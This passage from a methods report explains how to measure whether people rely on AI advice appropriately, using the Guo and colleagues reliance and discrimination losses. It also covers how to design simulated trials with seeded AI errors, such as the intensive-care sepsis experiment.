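### Why "follow it when it is right" fails as a standard

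Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one of them does. By the usual definition, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she could not have told them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when people follow the AI wherever it is more likely to be right. If a person is usually right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and doing so is still good judgement on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

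Researchers still judge reliance by outcomes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from two AI agents, defines over-reliance and under-reliance case by case and gives 0% as the optimal rate for both. Lowering both rates is a reasonable aim, but no team could reach 0% on both without already knowing the answers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition also leads to a contradiction. Human-AI teams often score higher than the person alone but lower than the AI alone. They would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and so diagnose over-reliance.

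*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives case counts that illustrate the contradiction in the ECG study described earlier. The clinicians made 840 readings with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right 68% of the time, but they followed it only 32% of the time. Telling the clinicians to trust the AI less would probably have made the results worse, even though more of their 282 wrong final answers came from accepting wrong advice (180) than from rejecting right advice (102). In 168 of those 180 cases, the clinician had already been wrong before seeing the advice.

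### Baseline, benchmark and the right reliance level

Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. She knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, but she does not know the correct answer. She must submit one of the two answers, and she picks the one with the higher expected score.

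To see what she would do in the 1,000 decisions, suppose the AI showed either high or low confidence with each recommendation. The 340 disagreement cases then divide as follows.

| AI's confidence | Disagreement cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 220 | 180 | 40 |
| Low | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 220 | 120 |

The figure 220 appears twice by coincidence. The split is invented, but an AI can perform this badly when its confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence items, though the 122 included items on which people agreed with it.

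The **reliance level** is the share of disagreement cases in which the person ends with the AI's answer:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer) = 202/340 = 59.4%

This is the same number as the switch fraction. The framework adds a right value to compare it with.

The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who ignores the details of each case and always submits the same partner's answer:

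R₀ = max(person's score alone, AI's score alone) = max(70%, 80%) = 80%

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together score higher than this baseline, and the clinicians' 80.6% is only just above it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on is kept, the team beats both of them exactly when the person's correct overrides of the AI outnumber the wrong ones. The clinicians made 72 correct overrides and 66 wrong ones, and the net gain of six correct decisions accounts for their entire 0.6-point lead.

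The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of the rational decision-maker when she uses the information on each case:

R = average over cases of max(expected score of person's answer, expected score of AI's answer)

When the AI's confidence is high, it is right in 82% of disagreements, so she follows it. When its confidence is low, it is right in 33%, so she keeps the person's answer. She gets 580 + 180 + 80 = 840 decisions right, or 84%. She follows the AI in 220 of the 340 disagreements, so the right reliance level is 64.7%.

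The **value of complementation** is the gap between benchmark and baseline:

Δ = R − R₀ = 84 − 80 = 4 points

The clinicians' actual score, B, is 3.4 points below the benchmark. They may have accepted the wrong amount of advice, or accepted it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the clinicians did. She has to accept 202 recommendations, so she takes them all from the high-confidence cases. She keeps the person's answer in the other 18 high-confidence cases and in all the low-confidence ones:

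Rᵐ = (580 + 202 × 180/220 + 18 × 40/220 + 80) / 1,000 = 82.85%

The two losses, as shares of the 4 points available, are:

**reliance loss** = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (84 − 82.85)/4 = 0.29

**discrimination loss** = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (82.85 − 80.6)/4 = 0.56

The remaining 0.15 is the share of the available gain that the clinicians achieved.

### What the clinicians got wrong

The clinicians relied on the AI slightly too little, but their main problem was failing to tell good advice from bad. The traditional counts put over-reliance at 64% and under-reliance at 8.25%, which suggested that the clinicians relied on the AI too much.

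If the clinicians responded only to the AI's confidence, these results imply that they followed it in about 179 of the 220 high-confidence cases and 23 of the 120 low-confidence ones. If they had instead followed it in 23 more high-confidence cases and no low-confidence ones, they would have made about 23 more right decisions while following the AI just as often. Following it in the remaining 18 high-confidence cases as well would have added about 11 more.

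The benchmark's rational decision-maker has a RAIR of 82% and an RSR of 67%, compared with the clinicians' 70% and 60%. She still abandons a third of her correct answers when the AI contradicts them, so an over-reliance rate of 33% in such cases can be consistent with the best possible use of the advice. Her sensitivity d′ would be about 1.34, compared with 0.78 for the clinicians.

The finding that clinicians relied slightly too little on the aid is the less certain half of the diagnosis. With 340 disagreement cases, the 95% margin of error on the observed reliance level is about 5 points, roughly the size of the gap. Guo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means recalculating every figure on many random resamples of the data. Resampling whole clinicians is safer than resampling single decisions, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

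Averaging over clinicians can also hide reliance loss. If half of them had followed the AI in 70% of disagreements and the other half in 49%, the average would still be 59.4%, but the reliance loss would be 0.50 and the discrimination loss 0.35. Guo and colleagues avoid this by calculating Rᵐ separately for each participant.

They acknowledge that the framework does not identify the cause of a discrimination loss, which may be that people misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or when they themselves are. They also expect that measures aimed at one loss will usually affect the other.

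### Three published experiments, reanalysed

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams scored higher than either the people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve the teams' scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people had relied on it too much, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and the teams achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Making people warier of the AI in general would therefore address only the small loss from over-reliance.

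Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of AI help. They reported that performance and acceptance of the AI's advice rose as the AI provided more information. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone outscored the human-AI teams in every condition they analysed. Even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance.

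Guo and colleagues also found that, in that experiment, telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting influential words in a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. This is a little surprising, since the figure is the same for every review. It may have made people compare the AI's accuracy with their own confidence in each case, but the reanalysis does not test this.

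In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the right reliance level but slightly increased discrimination loss. In their appendix, they repeat the analysis with a more cautious estimate of the benchmark and describe the opposite effect on reliance loss, yet state that the results support all the main conclusions. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the reanalysis is not good evidence that answering first improves reliance.

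### How much the rational decision-maker knows

The right reliance level depends on what information the tester assumes people could use. Without the confidence display, the rational decision-maker would know only that the AI is right in 65% of disagreements. She would always follow it and score 80%, so the right reliance level would be 100%. The clinicians' 59.4% would then look like severe under-reliance.

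A tester can also set the benchmark too high by overestimating what the clinicians could have worked out from the information they had. The clinicians saw the X-rays as well as the AI's confidence. Because every X-ray is different, a tester who treats each one as a separate piece of information can use the data to match it to the answer that turned out to be right. The benchmark then rises to 92%, the score of someone who picks the right answer whenever either the clinician or the AI has it. This is the same as the outcome-graded standard.

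Guo and colleagues therefore report two bounds. The upper bound treats every case as unique. The lower bound groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group, using held-out data to check that the groups are not too small. In the example, 84% is the lower bound. With the upper bound of 92%, the reliance loss falls to 0.15 and the discrimination loss rises to 0.80, so the main diagnosis is the same with either bound. The main reanalyses of the three experiments used the upper bound, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss. For the law-school questions, though, discrimination loss was also the larger loss with the grouped estimate.

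Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes defining complementary performance by the upper bound, because an average can hide failures on individual cases. In his example, each partner has an average loss of 2 and the team has an average loss of 1, yet on every case one of the partners has a loss of 0. Such failures matter in medicine, where a hospital will want to know about avoidable errors. He also proves that people who only choose between their own answer and the AI's can never exceed the bound, since the best they can do is choose correctly every time. The bound is still a poor standard for judging how people used advice, because they could not have known which partner to choose.

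Perfect choices between human and AI answers can be far more accurate than the choices a practical rule makes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on 3,957 items, many of which involved spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by an AI. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and one model on 65.3%, while choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. The paper also tested rules that used confidence scores to choose between the two answers. Even with the best-performing rule for each of 260 configurations, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better partner. Better rules may exist, but a tester who used 78.0% as the benchmark would be faulting people for missing a gain that these rules also missed.

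### First answers, reference answers and second looks

The framework requires each person's answer without the AI's influence. If an experiment did not record this, a tester can estimate it from other people's unaided answers to the same question. In the law-school reanalysis, Guo and colleagues model the human answer as a random draw from such answers, so some of the "disagreements" may be between the AI and an answer the participant would never have given.

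The tester also needs to know the right answers. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate. If 10% of the reference answers in the example were wrong at random, the value of complementation would appear to be 3.2 points instead of 4. The two losses would stay the same, because every difference in score would shrink by a fifth. Errors that favour one side distort the results more. If the experts who set the reference answers had seen the AI's output and tended to agree with it, the AI would seem better than it is, and people who correctly overruled it would seem to rely on it too little.

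Guo and colleagues describe the rational benchmark as an upper limit on what anyone in the experiment can achieve. This holds only if people end with either their own first answer or the AI's. In an X-ray study that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi analysed, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 14 of 288 readings, but the clinician's final answer was right in 10 of those 14. Perhaps the advice prompted a second look. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because there were only seven clinicians and they also abandoned 16 right answers that the AI had confirmed. But it shows that the limit can fail even in a task with two possible answers. When the answer is a number, such as the size of a nodule, people often settle on a value between their own estimate and the AI's, and Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

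### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose now that missing a fracture counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that, at each level of confidence, the AI reports a fracture in half of the disagreement cases and is equally accurate whichever answer it gives.

| AI's confidence | AI's answer | Cases | Cost of following the AI | Cost of following the person |
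|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fracture | 110 | 20 false alarms = 20 | 90 missed = 900 |
| High | No fracture | 110 | 20 missed = 200 | 90 false alarms = 90 |
| Low | Fracture | 60 | 40 false alarms = 40 | 20 missed = 200 |
| Low | No fracture | 60 | 40 missed = 400 | 20 false alarms = 20 |

The policy with the lowest loss is now to side with whoever reports a fracture, whatever the AI's confidence. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 170 of the 340 cases, so the right reliance level is 50%, and the clinicians' 59.4% is now slightly too high.

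The right level of reliance does not change steadily as misses are given more weight. The next table shows the results for three weightings of misses against false alarms, assuming that the clinicians' own errors in disagreement cases are split evenly between the two.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Right reliance level | Clinicians' 59.4% is | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
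| 1 | 64.7% | Too low | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 82.4% | Too low | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 50.0% | Too high | 0.07 | 0.87 |

At a ratio of 3, following the AI is worthwhile even when it reports a fracture with low confidence, because a false alarm is now relatively minor. At 10, accepting the AI's high-confidence "no fracture" is no longer safe enough when the clinician sees one. A hospital that doesn't know whether a miss is three or ten times as bad as a false alarm therefore can't determine whether its staff rely on the AI too little or too much. It can still conclude that they have trouble telling good advice from bad, since discrimination loss is the larger of the two losses at all three ratios.

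Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, extend the framework to situations where nobody can settle the payoffs. Their method checks whether a result holds across all proper scoring rules, which are scoring rules that reward honest probability estimates. They also introduce a measure of unused information, which compares the best score possible from a person's decisions alone with the best score possible from those decisions plus some further information:

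value of added information = R(decisions + information) − R(decisions)

The clinicians have not made full use of the AI's confidence if adding it to their final decisions would raise the best possible score a lot. Unlike the reliance level, this measure does not assume that people simply choose between two answers.

### When the AI is nearly always better

As an AI improves, a person can usefully overrule it in fewer cases. Suppose the AI in the example gets better at its low-confidence cases and is right in 58 of the 120 disagreements instead of 40. The baseline rises to 81.8% and the benchmark is now 82.2%, so the value of complementation is only 0.4 points.

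If the clinicians keep the same RAIR and RSR, they score about 80.8%, which is 1.4 points below the benchmark and a smaller shortfall than before. But the sum of the two losses rises from 0.85 to about 3.6, because the formula now divides by 0.4 instead of 4. If the AI improved a little more, to 60 of the 120, the value of complementation would be zero and the losses would be undefined. Beyond that point, the right reliance level jumps from 64.7% to 100%, although the difference barely affects the score. Testers should therefore always report the losses in points as well, and treat a distance from the right reliance level as unimportant where it barely lowers the score.

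*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically. It calculates the benefit of AI advice as what the advice could add to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. In the example, ideal use of the advice would add 14 points to the clinicians' 70%, and the penalty is 3.4 points, so the actual benefit is 10.6 points. The clinicians outscore the AI only because the penalty is smaller than the value of complementation, which is the 4 points by which ideal use would beat the AI alone.

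Their model deals mainly with one source of the penalty, which is that people count shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though both relied on the same blood test. When the overlap in evidence is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a stronger AI produces complementary performance, and an even stronger AI does better alone. When the overlap is very high, the assisted person never does best, however strong the AI is. In every version, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from an experiment, but the arithmetic of the example works the same way. With a value of complementation of 0.4 points, the clinicians could outscore the AI only if they made almost no avoidable mistakes in choosing between answers.

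## Building a simulated setting for the test

A tester needs cases with known answers, the answers people give before seeing the AI's advice, and enough wrong advice to see how people react to it. Ordinary work rarely provides all three. On a hospital ward, for example, nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, and a tester can't deliberately give a real patient's doctor bad advice. Most tests therefore take place in a setting that imitates the work.

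A simulated setting can leave out parts of the real job, but it must include whatever leads people to follow or reject advice there. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends identifying these factors by watching people work and interviewing them. For a doctor with forty scans to clear on a night shift, the important factor is the queue. Giving her forty scans on an ordinary screen, with a deadline, would reproduce her situation better than giving her one scan in a lifelike reading room.

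| Setting | Stakes | Time pressure and workload | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Imagined | Usually none | None |
| Computer-run task | Imagined, or a small payment | The tester can set them exactly | Usually none |
| Full simulator | Imagined, but observers are watching | Possible, at some cost in control | Actors or real colleagues |
| Live exercise | Reputation and some physical risk | Realistic, but hard for the tester to control | A real team, sometimes opponents |

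### Written cases and computer-run tasks

Written cases are the cheapest option, and everyone can read the same words. They work well for testing whether people recognise bad advice when they have the relevant facts in front of them. They are worse for testing whether people would look for those facts, because the writer has already picked them out. A doctor who reads "leaky heart valves" two lines above a recommendation for a high drug dose only has to connect the two, whereas at work she would also have to find the valve problem in the notes.

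The cases can also come from real patients. Kahn, Perer and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians AI advice on real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Real records keep the gaps and contradictions that writers of invented cases tend to remove, but they may not show which treatment was right. Patients with sepsis can die even after the best decisions, so a death does not prove that the treatment was wrong.

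A testbed is a simplified computer simulation of a job. People can search and open documents under time limits, and the software logs what they do. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes two. Facewise imitates the face-matching software at a security checkpoint, and READIT imitates a system that summarises and sorts news articles and reports for intelligence analysts. The designers visited working checkpoints and regularly consulted practitioners before and during the work.

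Lee and colleagues piloted their MATRIX questionnaire in a search for a terrorist threat that ran on MASTOPIA, a testbed from Arizona State University. According to ARLIS, an intelligence and security research laboratory, MASTOPIA combines OpenAI's GPT models with a system that retrieves documents for them and a set of simulated documents from the VAST Challenge competition. Participants have hundreds of documents to review, and the study's design calls for 110 members of the public.

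Because the documents are simulated, testers can know in advance what a correct report should contain. They have to save the model's answers and score them afterwards, since they can't predict how it will answer each participant. The task suits research on checking because people must decide which documents to open. It is less suited to predicting the behavior of professional analysts, because members of the public have no career at stake and no trained habits for handling sources. The testbed has not yet validated MATRIX either, since Lee and colleagues still list how a machine's responsiveness relates to trust and performance among their research questions.

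Testbeds are particularly useful for studying workload because a tester can double the queue and leave everything else unchanged. On a real ward, busy nights may also bring sicker patients. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces a testbed called STAR-SKY for studying workload, fatigue and trust together, but so far the only data come from a pilot study.

### Intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite

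A full simulator is a physical copy of the workplace. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The doctor examined each patient, chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure), and could ask for a senior opinion. The AI's recommendation then appeared on a screen, and the doctor chose the doses again.

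Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. This question separates disagreement from alarm, since a doctor may prefer a different dose and still think the AI's dose would do no harm.

Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports that they rejected 92% of the unsafe ones, but this includes cases in which a doctor only asked for a senior opinion. Including those cases inflates the figure, because doctors asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice.

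Doctors who stopped a recommendation did not always ignore it. The weight-of-advice measure showed that doctors adjusted their own doses about as far towards unsafe recommendations as towards safe ones, with no significant difference. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, which is a reason to include that option in a simulation. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%.

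The simulator also made it possible to study pressure from a colleague. In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor saw, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe recommendation through. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a longtime colleague might be more persuasive than a stranger.

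Even this setting left out much of the job. The doctors had no time pressure, made one decision per patient, and prescribed exact hourly doses, whereas they would normally set a target and let the nurse adjust the dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) adds that doctors could not watch a patient over time or discuss the case with several colleagues, and that these features of real hospital work make experiments there nearly impossible to standardise. The 83% therefore applies to doctors with time to think, and may be lower on a full ward.

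Real teams are easier to study when the simulation is part of their training. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, during their yearly simulation course. Each team treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, using a self-adjusting ventilator that every participant had worked with for at least six months. The researchers coded 9,850 events from video recordings.

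In the better-performing teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely than chance to suggest a new diagnosis or voice a doubt. Consulting a colleague had the opposite association. The study was observational, so it does not show that consulting the ventilator caused either behaviour. It also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't measure over-reliance. Its advantage is that participants' trust came from nearly three years of use on average, rather than from a ten-minute briefing.

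### Soldiers at the table, in the field and in a virtual copy

In 2023, the US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. As part of the center's work, an army laboratory studied how much soldiers trust armed drones and armed four-legged robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, although their online abstract gives only "over 80".

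| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four drone systems over two days |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used simulated versions of an armed drone and an armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Took part in mock battles with simulated munitions, by day and night, over three weeks |
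| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used newly connected equipment, including AI mission planning, in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones, and 6 worked with the armed robot |

The table-top exercise was the cheapest and the only one that could cover equipment that did not yet exist, but the soldiers in it could only report how they expected to feel about a robot. The force-on-force exercise was the best opportunity to see trust change with use. Eleven members of one platoon filled in questionnaires before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions.

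Live equipment also fails in unplanned ways. In the live-fire event, the researchers gave three groups drones that performed with varying success, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators could align its sights and finish a practice round. Such failures help researchers study trust in that equipment, but they make comparisons difficult because the soldiers did not all experience the same faults.

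The virtual environment avoided this problem. The researchers took its terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise, and added the operator and equipment mistakes and difficulties they had seen there and in the live exercise. It also used the same controllers. A live exercise is too expensive to repeat for every design change, but testers who have observed one can simulate its failures at the same point in the scenario for every participant. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, lists motion capture and performance measures among the data from the virtual events, which would be useful for studying reliance directly.

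It is still unclear whether soldiers trust the virtual weapons as they would the real ones. Mezzacappa and colleagues report no trust levels for any event, and they found that the first version of their questionnaire may not measure trust clearly. Anyone who copies this method should compare the same measurements from live and virtual settings before relying on the virtual setting alone.

### The real AI, a scripted one or a hidden operator

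Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 15 used an actual AI and 7 a simulated one. They accept simulation as a common method but warn that people may treat an unrealistic AI differently from a real one.

The real AI is the natural choice for validating a particular product, because its errors occur at their true frequency and with their usual warning signs. However, a good product makes few errors, and testers can't choose when they occur. Festor and colleagues avoided both problems by writing every recommendation themselves. Scripted recommendations also let testers study a system before anyone has built it. But the results then apply to an imaginary product, and are useful only to the extent that it resembles the real one.

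When participants can say anything and no script could cover it, testers can have a hidden human operator write the AI's replies. Bienefeld and colleagues write that research on human-AI teams has mainly used this method. But the operator makes human mistakes and hesitates when unsure, whereas a language model may produce a fluent false answer in two seconds. Prepared replies and a fixed delay reduce the difference. Testers can now often use a real language model for this kind of conversation, as MASTOPIA illustrates.

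For an aid that gives one recommendation per case, a sensible compromise is to run the real AI on a large set of cases beforehand and replay its recorded advice. All participants then see the same real errors, in an order the tester chose. This works less well if users can ask the aid follow-up questions.

### Where seeded errors come from and what they should look like

A seeded error is a wrong piece of advice placed in a test on purpose. The best source is the product's own mistakes on past cases. Errors can also come from observing people at work, as in the soldiers' virtual environment. If neither source gives enough errors, experts can write them. Three doctors on the research team wrote the six cases for the intensive-care experiment. Nagendran and colleagues report that other doctors who tested the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Reversing the AI's answers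 at random takes less work but may produce mistakes that no real system would make, such as calling an obvious fracture normal.

Seeded errors should come with the same warning signs as real ones. In the example of 1,000 decisions, two-thirds of the AI's errors in disagreement cases came with low confidence. If testers scattered the same errors without regard to confidence, the rational benchmark would fall from 84% to 80%. Clinicians who had learned to use the confidence display at work would also seem worse at judging advice than they are.

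In the intensive-care experiment, Nagendran and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not look clearly more at the explanations, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Each patient's safe and unsafe recommendations also came with identical explanations, so studying them would have done little to help a doctor spot the error. The result is relevant to systems that fail without warning, but it provides little evidence about explanations that reveal a fault.

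Testers also have to decide how obvious and how harmful the errors should be. One unsafe recommendation in the experiment was to raise noradrenaline sharply in a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers chose extreme errors because nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis, but specialists can agree on what is dangerous. Extreme errors are easier to catch, so the 17% of unsafe recommendations that doctors failed to stop is probably a minimum, and subtler errors might get through more often.

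Experts may disagree about whether subtle errors are errors at all. Testers should include errors that range from subtle to obvious, have experts rate each one for harm and ease of detection, and report the results by severity. Festor and colleagues recommend that researchers doing similar work base the line between safe and unsafe advice on expert panels, the user's legal liability, or both. Testers should also check that participants can find the facts they need to spot each error, because without those facts, following the advice may be the right decision.

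### Where to place the errors

Every doctor in the intensive-care experiment received safe advice on the first patient, to establish some trust. The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. Starting this way helps avoid a poor impression of the AI, which Raees and Papangelis list among the factors that made reliance less appropriate. But a flawless start can make people more trusting than they would be at work. The opening cases should resemble the experience users will have had with the product by the time the results apply to them.

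Errors should not come at regular intervals or always fall on the same cases. Each of the six sepsis patients had a safe and an unsafe version, and the order varied between doctors. If a patient had appeared only with bad advice, a tester could not have told whether doctors had trouble with the advice or with the patient.

### How adding errors changes trust

Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases. Someone who works through 50 cases will see one wrong recommendation on average, so testers need about 5,000 decisions to observe 100 reactions to wrong advice. Raising the error rate to 20% reduces that to about 500, but each participant will see about ten wrong recommendations, and those who notice them will probably trust the aid less. The trial then measures trust in a less accurate aid than the one people will use.

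AI advice in published experiments often contains even more errors. The advice was wrong in 24% of cases in the mammography study, unsafe in a third of trials in the intensive-care experiment, and wrong in just over half of Choudhury and colleagues' cases.

Participants who become warier in such a test are responding sensibly. Suppose they perform like the clinicians in the 1,000 decisions, who, without the AI, were wrong in 27.5% of the cases it got right and right in 60% of the cases it got wrong. The AI is then right in 65% of disagreements at the test's 20% error rate, but in 96% at the product's 2% rate. At work, a clinician who disagrees with the aid should therefore nearly always defer to it unless she has a specific reason not to. In the test, she should keep to her own judgment much more often, so trust that is well calibrated to the test is too low for the product.

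Testers can recalculate their results for the true error rate, but this corrects only part of the problem. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe and the intensive-care doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones in every 1,000. Most doctors would soon find that intolerable. But they might stop far fewer safe recommendations if they rarely saw a dangerous one. Festor and colleagues included more safe than unsafe cases to preserve some trust, but they used only one error rate, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the doctors stopping 29% of safe recommendations.

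The cleanest way to measure how people react to a rare error is to give each participant a long run of correct advice with a single error near the end. In a run of 50 cases, this keeps the error rate at 2%, and no earlier error has damaged the participant's trust. Each participant provides only one such reaction, which is practical for X-rays that take 30 seconds each but not for simulated patients who take five minutes each.

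When that is too expensive, testers can run the main trial at a 20% error rate and add a smaller group at 2%. The smaller group will see few errors but plenty of right advice, so comparing how the two groups respond to right advice should show whether the extra errors reduced trust. For example, if the smaller group follows right advice in 85% of disagreements and the main group in only 70%, the extra errors have probably made people warier. The main trial would then probably understate over-reliance on the real product and overstate under-reliance.

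Testers can also check within the main trial whether seeded errors reduce people's trust in the aid. They can compare how often people follow right advice before and after their first seeded error, and ask at several points in how many of the next 20 cases they expect the aid to be right. If the average answer falls from 19 to 15, the early cases are a better guide to behaviour at work than the later ones. Withholding the correct answers until the end limits the loss of trust, because people then react only to errors they notice themselves. Extreme errors are the most noticeable, which is another reason to use them sparingly.

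It would be a mistake to tell participants that the aid is right 98% of the time and then give them wrong advice in every fifth case. The claim is false for the test cases, and participants may notice. Testers can instead say truthfully that they have included cases where the aid is more likely to be wrong. This may make participants more cautious, but it gives them a reason not to judge the product by the test.

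### Deception and debriefing

Festor and colleagues gave intensive-care doctors advice from a fictitious AI, which the doctors believed was real and had performed well on past data. The nurse who urged them to accept dangerous doses was reading from a script. Imperial College London and the UK Health Research Authority approved the study, and every doctor gave written consent. Military research has comparable requirements. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) report in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* that a review board approved their study and that they followed the Defense Department's rules for protecting participants.

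Some deception is hard to avoid, because a doctor who knows that two of six recommendations are deliberately wrong will look for the errors. Testers can reduce the deception by replaying a real product's advice, and by warning participants that some recommendations may be wrong but not saying how many. A review board will want to know why these measures are not enough before it approves greater deception.

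Afterwards, Festor and colleagues told every doctor that the recommendations were artificial, so that the experiment would not bias their view of later AI tools. Telling participants is especially important when they will later use the product being tested. A radiologist who has just seen it fail in one case in five needs to know its true error rate, and which suggestions were wrong and why. Otherwise, her trust in it may be less justified when she returns to work than it was before the test.

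Some participants will also learn that they made a mistake that could have killed a patient. The two junior doctors who gave in to the nurse deserved to be told that she had been trying to persuade them. Bienefeld and colleagues offer a good model for these conversations. Their participants were anonymous and could withdraw at any time, and experienced trainers reviewed the video with each team after its scenario. If colleagues from the same ward have not taken part yet, testers should ask participants to keep the details to themselves, since a single conversation can reveal where the errors are.

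## Designing and running the trial with people

Once the cases and errors are ready, testers have to decide who sees which advice. If they assign participants at random to conditions, called arms, a difference in results between the arms is unlikely to come from differences between the groups of people in them.

### The arms and the questions they answer

A full trial has four arms: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI, and the person with the AI plus an intervention, such as a warning label or a training session. The last column of the table is based on the 1,000 decisions and the assumption that the intervention raises RSR from 60% to 70% and leaves RAIR at 70%.

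| Comparison | Question | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | Does the aid improve people's decisions? | 80.6% against 70% |
| Person with AI against AI alone | Do people add anything to the AI's own answers? | 80.6% against 80% |
| Person with AI and intervention against person with AI | Do people use the aid better with the intervention? | 81.8% against 80.6% |
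| Person with AI and intervention against AI alone | Is the whole arrangement better than letting the AI decide? | 81.8% against 80% |

The AI-alone arm needs no participants, because testers can run the AI on the same cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial of 50 physicians described earlier, included such an arm. Without it, readers might have concluded that the language model had little to offer. A chatbot's score depends on the wording of the question, so testers should settle the prompts in advance and publish them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical-care physicians, made a similar comparison by calculating how often the physicians would have chosen the best treatment if they had always agreed with the AI.

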